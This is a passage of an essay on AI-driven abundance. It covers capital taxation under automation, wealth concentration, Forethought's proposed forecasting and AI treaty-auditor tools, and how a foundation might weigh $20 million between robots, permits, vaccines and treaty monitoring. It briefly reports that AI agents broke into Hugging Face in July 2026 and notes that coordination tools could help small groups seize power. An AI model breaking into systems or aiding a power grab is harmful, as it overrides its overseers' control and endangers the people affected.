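National income has risen by a fifth but tax revenue by only 6 per cent, and workers have lost 16.8 after tax. The government could make up that loss by taxing capital income at 38 per cent, which would still leave owners with 52, compared with 32 before. The larger economy can therefore pay for full compensation, but only if the government nearly doubles the tax on capital income, which its richest citizens will oppose.

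Owners can also move their money abroad. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments already tax capital income more lightly than wages, and that automation would make moving money easier. Suppose two countries hold equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax, and investors then put all new money into the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after around a decade. At 100 per cent, which Trammell and Patel consider possible in a fully automated economy, this takes less than a year.

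The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposes in *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* that the European Union test its tax and benefit systems against sudden automation. In one scenario, half of all knowledge work would become automatable within three to five years, instead of the 20 to 25 years that planners commonly assume. The test would show, for example, whether unemployment funds could cope if banks, law firms and public offices all cut staff at once. It would be useful even if Lambert and Schindler are right about the present.

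### If machines could do all the work

Trammell and Patel consider a later stage, when AI and robots can do everything people do. Until now, they argue, investment has tended to raise wages because people have to run the machines. A worker has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers multiply, workers become more valuable. But if robots can use the hammers, owners can keep investing without hiring anyone, and eventually almost all income goes to capital.

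People would then be about as unequal in income as they are in what they own. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half have about half of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014, and Trammell and Patel think an automated economy could easily exceed it.

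As a remedy, they propose a worldwide tax on capital at rates that rise with wealth. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that they have gone straight to an extreme case. For labour's share of income to fall to zero, machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital would have to keep growing for ever without its return falling too low to attract savers. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because new machines make old ones obsolete and investors want compensation for the loss.

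Albrecht accepts that labour's share of national income could still fall, perhaps from 60 to 30 per cent. If income doubled at the same time, workers as a group would earn as much as before, and if it tripled they would earn 50 per cent more. Under these conditions, a tax on capital could hurt the workers it was meant to help, because companies would invest less and each would have fewer machines to work with.

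The two sides mostly describe different stages of automation, and a government may not know which stage it is in. A tax that made sense once wages had almost disappeared could reduce wages if introduced too soon. Trammell and Patel mention a flat consumption tax, with the revenue returned equally to everyone, which would not discourage saving. It would let people without work share in the output, but it wouldn't stop ownership from becoming more concentrated. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also favour a tax-funded basic income if nearly all income goes to capital.

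### Why anyone would pay

Such payments take a smaller share of national income as average income rises. Suppose a decent life costs 30 per person when average income is 100. Paying everyone that amount takes 30 per cent of national income. If average income rises tenfold, it takes 3 per cent, and if it rises a thousandfold, 0.03 per cent. In the last case, people who together received 1 per cent of all income could support the entire population by giving away 3 per cent of their income. These figures assume that rents don't rise along with incomes.

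Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, doubt that those in power would pay even a small amount. They argue that states build schools, roads and hospitals largely because productive citizens pay more tax and because rulers need public support to stay in power. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to build them. Drago and Laine call this problem the intelligence curse and compare it to the way states that depend on oil revenue often neglect their people. Competition could make it worse, since a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind one that didn't.

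Experience with oil shows that a country's wealth doesn't by itself ensure that its people are provided for. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, although a basic health service would have cost them a small part of their income, and infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010.

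Eibl and Hertog explain the difference partly by the threat of revolt, which persuaded some rulers to buy off their people with welfare. England after the Swing riots only partly fits this explanation. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that voters who lived near the riots became more likely to elect politicians who favoured parliamentary reform, which followed in 1832. But the reform did not give farm labourers the vote, and two years later Parliament made poor relief harsher. Drago and Laine expect revolt to work less well in future, because AI surveillance and cheap drones could help a government suppress it. Trammell and Patel reply that people no longer needed for production may still be able to cause enough damage to demand a share. But if that power came from engineered viruses, it would be one of the dangers described in the previous section.

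Democracy is a safer source of pressure on governments to share wealth. Norway also depends partly on oil, and its public fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This makes their comparison with oil states less alarming for the United States and Europe than for autocracies. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should get easier while democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work. Voters may still lose their influence, however, once the state can manage without their labour, taxes and military service.

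Norway had democratic institutions before it found oil, so timing matters. Workers are likewise better able to secure a share of an automated economy while companies and governments still depend on them. Even then, a government can still cut the yearly payments it promised. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend to save money, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could.

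If a government gave people shares, it could cut off the income only by taking the shares back, which is harder than leaving a payment out of the budget. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a grant to every newborn child. Some people would still sell their shares, spend the money and have no wage to fall back on, so Trammell and Patel also consider limiting how quickly people could spend what they own.

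## What the same effort could achieve elsewhere

It costs far less to draft a law that gives every newborn some shares, or to test how a tax system would cope with sudden automation, than to build robots. A foundation with $20 million could fund many projects like these instead. The argument for leaving abundance to the market depends on some of them being a better use of the money.

### Tools that reduce risk directly

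In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Forethought proposes speeding up three groups of AI applications that could lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster:

- tools for judging and forecasting, such as systems that check facts or predict what a new technology will do
- tools for coordination, such as negotiation assistants and systems that check whether countries are keeping a treaty
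- tools against specific risks, such as automated AI safety research, stronger information security and screening that stops people from making dangerous viruses

To survive a danger, people have to see it coming and choose a response, agree on that response, and carry it out. Forethought ranks these tools above indirect routes such as better crops because each group of tools helps directly with one of those steps.

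The earlier arithmetic on crops supports that ranking, but Forethought's tools depend on chains of events too. A forecast lowers risk only if it is right, a leader believes it and the leader acts differently as a result. If each of these three conditions had a 20 per cent chance (an invented figure), the forecast would help in fewer than one case in a hundred.

A funder can speed up such tools without writing the software. For example, a good public test of negotiation skill would give developers a target and let them train AI systems against it automatically. Sometimes the obstacle is a clumsy interface or a ministry that doesn't trust the product. Anyone can work on these problems without permission, while delaying a dangerous technology often requires wide agreement.

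Forethought suggested in March 2025 that perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should make these tools a focus, and that more than half might do so later. It argued that few people had explored the area and that those who did could direct large amounts of AI labour. Many people can also build tools at the same time, whereas those in politics often compete to influence a few decisions. The 30 per cent figure is a judgement, not a calculation. Someone who expects companies to build most of the tools anyway might prefer 5 per cent.

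### How two of the tools would work

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a service called ambient superforecasting, after the "superforecasters" who predict world events unusually well. Someone might ask it, "Will household robots be common soon?" The service would then:

1. turn the question into several precise ones, such as whether companies will sell ten million general-purpose home robots in 2030
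2. look for similar cases, such as how quickly families bought dishwashers, then search for recent news and estimate a probability for each precise question
3. summarise the answers, explaining how the precise questions might differ from what the user meant and where its own record is weak

Forethought judges that current AI systems already forecast about as well as strong human forecasters. They can keep improving because events eventually show who was right. A common measure is the Brier score:

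score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Developers can train a system on thousands of such results. They can also take a model trained only on text written before 2016 and ask it to forecast events in 2016.

This feedback is least useful for rare disasters. Suppose a system gives 100 separate events a 1 per cent chance each, and two of them happen. The forecasts may have been too low, but there was a 26 per cent chance of two or more events even if every forecast was right. Forethought acknowledges that past frequencies are least helpful for some of the most important questions, and that AI systems often fail to detect when a question is unlike those they were trained on.

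The other tool is for agreements between parties that don't trust each other. In its overview of the design sketches, Forethought proposes confidential monitoring systems that would act as trusted intermediaries, so each party could prove something about its secrets without revealing them.

Suppose two countries agree to stop training more powerful AI models. Each wants to check the other's data centres, but neither will let foreign inspectors read its military files. They could choose an AI auditor together and agree on its questions, such as whether any training run exceeded a certain size. The auditor would examine one country's chip logs and electricity records, and ask for anything that seemed to be missing. It would give both countries only its answers, and its operators would then delete the records.

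The difficult part is trusting the auditor. Each country would have to be sure that it was running the agreed software, had no hidden instructions and couldn't leak what it read. It could also miss an undisclosed data centre, so the countries would still need satellites and physical inspections. Even partial success could be valuable, because in Gan's example cheaper monitoring makes a pause between rivals worth keeping for longer.

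### Whether companies would build these tools anyway

If the prospect of profit is a reason not to fund household robots, it is also a reason not to fund much of Forethought's list. Banks and insurers pay for good forecasts, and nearly every large company buys security software. Lawyers would pay for help in negotiating a merger. AI companies fund some safety research because customers want systems that do what they ask.

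Forethought again answers that getting a protective tool even a few months sooner can matter. The version that makes the most money may also be the wrong one for reducing risk. A hedge fund wants to keep its forecasts from competitors, while two governments deciding whether to trust each other need forecasts they can both see, from a system with a public record. A foundation would therefore add more by paying for open forecasts and published scores than by investing in a forecasting company.

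The market argument is weakest for treaty monitoring. Governments are almost the only customers, and they have little reason to buy a monitoring system before they have a treaty. But they may never sign a treaty without a way to monitor it. A grant could pay for a working prototype that negotiators can inspect, as the energy grants in Howell's study paid for prototypes before investors would commit.

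Critics might also doubt that software written now will still be useful when better AI arrives. Forethought replies that a tool can be worth building even if the next model makes it obsolete, provided it helps during a critical period. Trust also takes time to earn. A forecasting service that starts publishing in 2026 will have a four-year record in 2030, which a better service launched that year couldn't match.

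Different tools may share the same faults, since many will probably run on a few companies' models. If five ministries use five services built on one model, getting the same answer from all five is little better evidence than getting it from one. A funder could reduce this problem by paying for competing systems and testing whether they make the same mistakes.

A harder objection is that rivals may understand each other perfectly and still want incompatible things. Accurate forecasts won't persuade a president who would rather win than share to change course. Forethought admits that deep disagreements about values could remain even if all its tools worked.

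Even when both sides would gain from a deal, each has a reason to mislead the mediator. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know only their own value for an item, and each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary scheme can achieve every worthwhile trade in such a case without an outside subsidy. The best unsubsidised scheme lets them trade only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 above the seller's, which loses about 16 per cent of the possible gain. An AI mediator might do better if it could examine evidence of what each side really wants, but rivals are reluctant to grant that access.

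### When better coordination makes things worse

Forethought warns that coordination tools could help small groups take power and keep it. Plotters have always had to worry that one of them would talk. If 20 people plan a coup and each has a 95 per cent chance of staying loyal, the chance that nobody betrays the plan is only 36 per cent. An AI system that checked their messages and movements might raise each person's reliability to 99 per cent, and the chance of keeping the secret would then be 82 per cent. (These figures are illustrative.)

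Tools that make promises binding also make threats more believable, so a government could use them to extort concessions. Forecasting tools may most benefit whoever can afford the most computing power. Forethought's best guess is that forecasting tools would do more good than harm, particularly if many people could use them, but it calls this a judgement worth revisiting.

A funder can favour coordination tools that are less useful to plotters. For example, Forethought's overview includes systems that would let citizens hold institutions to account in detail, perhaps by comparing an agency's public statements with its internal records. But the danger of misuse still weakens the general case for coordination tools over, say, household robots, which may do little to reduce risk but are also unlikely to help anyone stage a coup.

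### Which changes AI brings first

Forethought's work on the order of AI's effects offers abundance a larger role. In *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, Forethought compares three possible paths:

- In a silent intelligence explosion, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly. Superintelligence then arrives in a world much like today's.
- In a turbocharged economy, AI first speeds up growth in many industries. People learn by trial and error to manage AI agents about as capable as humans, and superintelligence comes later.
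- In an "epistemics first" path, AI changes how people find information and make decisions before it changes much else.

Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous but doubts that it is inevitable. Technology rarely advances in one large jump, and today's systems already seem close to being able to transform other areas. If the order in which AI transforms different areas isn't fixed yet, people could try to leave the silent path by speeding up useful AI applications that contribute little to superintelligence.

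The timing of growth provides a better argument for some abundance technology than a general appeal to growth. Suppose AI will double a country's income. If that happens five years before superintelligence, the government can tax the extra income, spend more on safety and learn from smaller accidents. If superintelligence comes first, the extra wealth arrives too late to help with the most dangerous step. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that society would behave more cautiously if it received more of AI's wealth before AI posed catastrophic risks.

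Very rapid economic growth could leave society either better prepared or in turmoil, so getting rich first doesn't guarantee a better outcome. New technologies could also lead to wars. Two countries with the same average income could therefore enter the most dangerous period in very different conditions.

For this path, Forethought recommends technical and legal rules for AI agents, safeguards against concentrated power, and help for liberal governments that might otherwise fall behind private companies. These measures could determine who benefits from cheap goods, though they wouldn't make goods cheaper. Forethought also thinks people alive before the first big changes should focus especially on those changes, because later workers and AI systems can deal with later problems but can't go back to the earlier ones.

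A $20 million robotics grant is too small to change the order. In the earlier example, it brought household robots forward by about nine hours, while the paths differ by years. A government or large AI company has more influence because it can decide how much computing power goes to medicine, robotics or making AI more capable.

### Rowing and steering

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, compares the world to a ship in *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, a 2021 post on his blog, Cold Takes. People who row make the ship go faster by advancing science, technology and growth. People who steer look ahead and try to change where it is going. His other categories include equity, which means making life fairer for the people on board.

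In Karnofsky's terms, speeding up household robots is "rowing", which means moving faster toward where the world is already heading. Building a tool to monitor treaties is "steering", which means changing where the world is heading. A vaccine for poor countries is closest to "equity", where he puts medical research for people whom companies would otherwise neglect.

He thinks the historical record supports the rowers. Growth seems to have improved most people's lives over the past two centuries, though he isn't sure why, and he is less certain about the much longer period before industry. He also credits equity, in the form of civil rights, safety nets and foreign aid, with much of the improvement. He thinks steering has a poor record, because communism aimed at a particular distant future and failed badly, and he found few or no clear cases of people successfully changing an event more than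 10 or 20 years away.

Karnofsky still favours more steering because he thinks advanced AI and climate change are easier to foresee than most earlier turning points. If he is right, the past record of steering is a poor guide to what it can do now. But people who steered badly in the past also thought they could foresee what was coming. This uncertainty is a reason to favour work whose success people can check within a few years, such as a prototype treaty monitor, over plans for the distant future.

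He is also wary of a dramatic acceleration in progress, even though rowing has usually been good so far. One of his doubts applies to household robots, since people who spend less time on chores may use the extra hours to compete for money and status. If one lawyer uses the time to work longer and rivals have to do the same, the robots have given them no more leisure. But some people would spend the time with their children, so the doubt is a reason to count the benefit carefully rather than dismiss it.

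### Which problems can wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes abundance among its "grand challenges", developments that will force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions. Forethought notes that technology raised average incomes by about 1 per cent a year over the past century, enough to make people about 2.7 times richer. If AI produced a century of that progress in a decade, incomes would have to grow by more than 10 per cent a year to keep pace, and robot labour could add much more. Forethought warns that rules protecting established interests might limit these gains.

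Some work on abundance could wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, searching for promising drugs by hand makes a difference only until that AI arrives. Forethought would leave some problems of this kind until later. It gives priority to dangers that will appear before AI can help with them, and to opportunities that will close.

The opportunity for a power-sharing agreement could close. While neither the United States nor China knows which will lead in AI, both might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to sign. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and very capable AI might not shorten that much. A monitoring system would be useless if it arrived after the race was over.

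By the same test, much of the software for a laundry robot can wait for better AI. Reforming power permits is harder to postpone because legislatures work slowly. A neglected vaccine falls in between, because AI may find a promising design sooner but doctors will still have to test it. A child who dies of malaria next year can't benefit from a vaccine that arrives later. Forethought's test is about the long-term course of civilization, so a funder who cares mainly about preventing deaths now should give it less weight.

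### Where funders are putting their money

The largest philanthropic funders are supporting both abundance and protection from AI.

Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, provided half of the initial $120 million for Coefficient Giving's effort to speed up growth and lower living costs (Berger and Reid, *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, 2025). Other donors provided the rest. Berger and Reid say the commitment was for three years because political support for the work could disappear quickly.

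The fund pays mostly for advocacy and research. Coefficient Giving lists housing rules, innovation policy, energy, clinical trials and more capable government among its areas, but not the manufacture of profitable goods. These choices are consistent with much of the market argument, because the fund mainly targets obstacles that private investors can't easily remove.

Berger and Reid report that the organisation had given almost $27 million for housing reform since 2015. One recipient helped pass New York's "City of Yes", which city planners expect to add 80,000 homes over 15 years. If the grants deserve only 1 per cent of the credit, they would account for 800 of those homes. Even if all $27 million had gone to New York, that would be about $34,000 in grants per extra home, and builders would pay for construction. The money supported reforms in several states, so the true cost could be lower.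 But the 80,000 is a forecast, and nobody knows exactly what the city would have done without the campaign.

Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion this year, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The announced minimum for its abundance fund averages $40 million a year, or 2 per cent of that. A single grant to Redwood Research, an AI safety group, was worth $36 million. When AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the attack.

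Berger, the chief executive, told Smith that Redwood and similar organisations would not exist without philanthropy. He thinks donors should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack a clear market or the support of most voters. Donors can also pay for technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate. He is defending his own grants, but the Hugging Face case is at least one example of a safety group that proved useful after years of support.

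The OpenAI Foundation, which holds a large stake in OpenAI, is also splitting its money between several causes. Its website describes an initial $25 billion commitment to two programmes, one for life sciences and curing diseases and the other for AI resilience, meaning practical ways to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. In March 2026, OpenAI said the foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on these two areas, as well as on jobs and community programmes, but did not say how much would go to each.

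The health programme was the most developed at the time, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. Its projects include mapping how Alzheimer's disease develops and making scientific datasets open. The datasets fit the argument for public support especially well, because many researchers can use them, whereas a company that paid for them would probably keep them private. Jacob Trefethen, whose list of neglected vaccines appeared earlier, leads the programme.

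The American government has a larger scientific programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine federal datasets, supercomputers and AI models into a shared research platform. Its priority fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy and critical materials, which could make ordinary goods cheaper, and semiconductors, which could speed up AI. Federal agencies can open data that no company has the right to publish, so companies pursuing profit would not achieve this on their own.

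Private funding could grow quickly too. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Donors who gave away a tenth each year would spend about $37 billion. If 1 per cent of that went to technical AI safety research, it would add $370 million to the roughly $100 million a year that Fist and colleagues estimate the field now receives. Funding would be almost five times as large, so an extra dollar would increase it by about a fifth as much in percentage terms. The better uses that look neglected today may therefore attract plenty of money but still lack good researchers.

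### Four uses of $20 million

The foundation might compare household robots with faster permits for power lines, a vaccine for a neglected disease and a treaty monitor. The figures that follow are invented, except for the world population of eight billion. Suppose current yearly spending is $10 billion on the robots, $50 million on the vaccine and $20 million on the monitor. Under the square-root rule used earlier, an extra $20 million spent in one year would bring the robots forward by about nine hours, the vaccine by about two months and the monitor by about five months.

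That rule doesn't apply to permits, because doubling a campaign's budget doesn't make a legislature act twice as fast. Suppose instead that the campaign has a 10 per cent chance of halving a six-year wait for permits, and otherwise achieves nothing. On average, it would bring each new power line forward by about three and a half months.

If having household robots for a year were worth $100 billion to the public, getting them nine hours sooner would be worth about $100 million. That is five times the grant, an excellent return by ordinary standards. But if the vaccine saved 100,000 lives a year, getting it two months sooner would save about 18,000 people. Getting the robots sooner would be worth more only if a life were valued at less than about $5,500.

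For the treaty monitor, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that rivals seriously negotiate a pause in AI development, and a 2 per cent chance that having the monitor five months sooner makes the difference. Suppose also that a successful pause would cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points:

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

With eight billion people alive, that is worth 800,000 lives on average, far more than the vaccine. But if two of the three figures are ten times too high, it is worth only 8,000, less than half the number the vaccine would save. Researchers can measure a vaccine's benefit in a trial, but they can only guess the chance that a prototype will rescue a negotiation. A funder's choice between the two will depend largely on how much the funder trusts such guesses.

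| Candidate | Market reward | Average speed-up from $20 million | Effect on transition risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robots | High, because families pay for them | About nine hours | Little, since people who lose their jobs need cheaper rent and food more |
| Faster permits for power lines | High for builders, but officials gain nothing from being quicker | About three and a half months per line, with a high chance of no effect | Mixed: cheaper electricity for households, or faster AI if data centres buy it |
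| Vaccine for a neglected disease | Low, because patients can't pay enough | About two months | Little, although it could save many lives |
| Treaty monitor | Very low until governments want a treaty | About five months | Possibly large if rivals agree to a pause, but similar tools could help small groups seize power |
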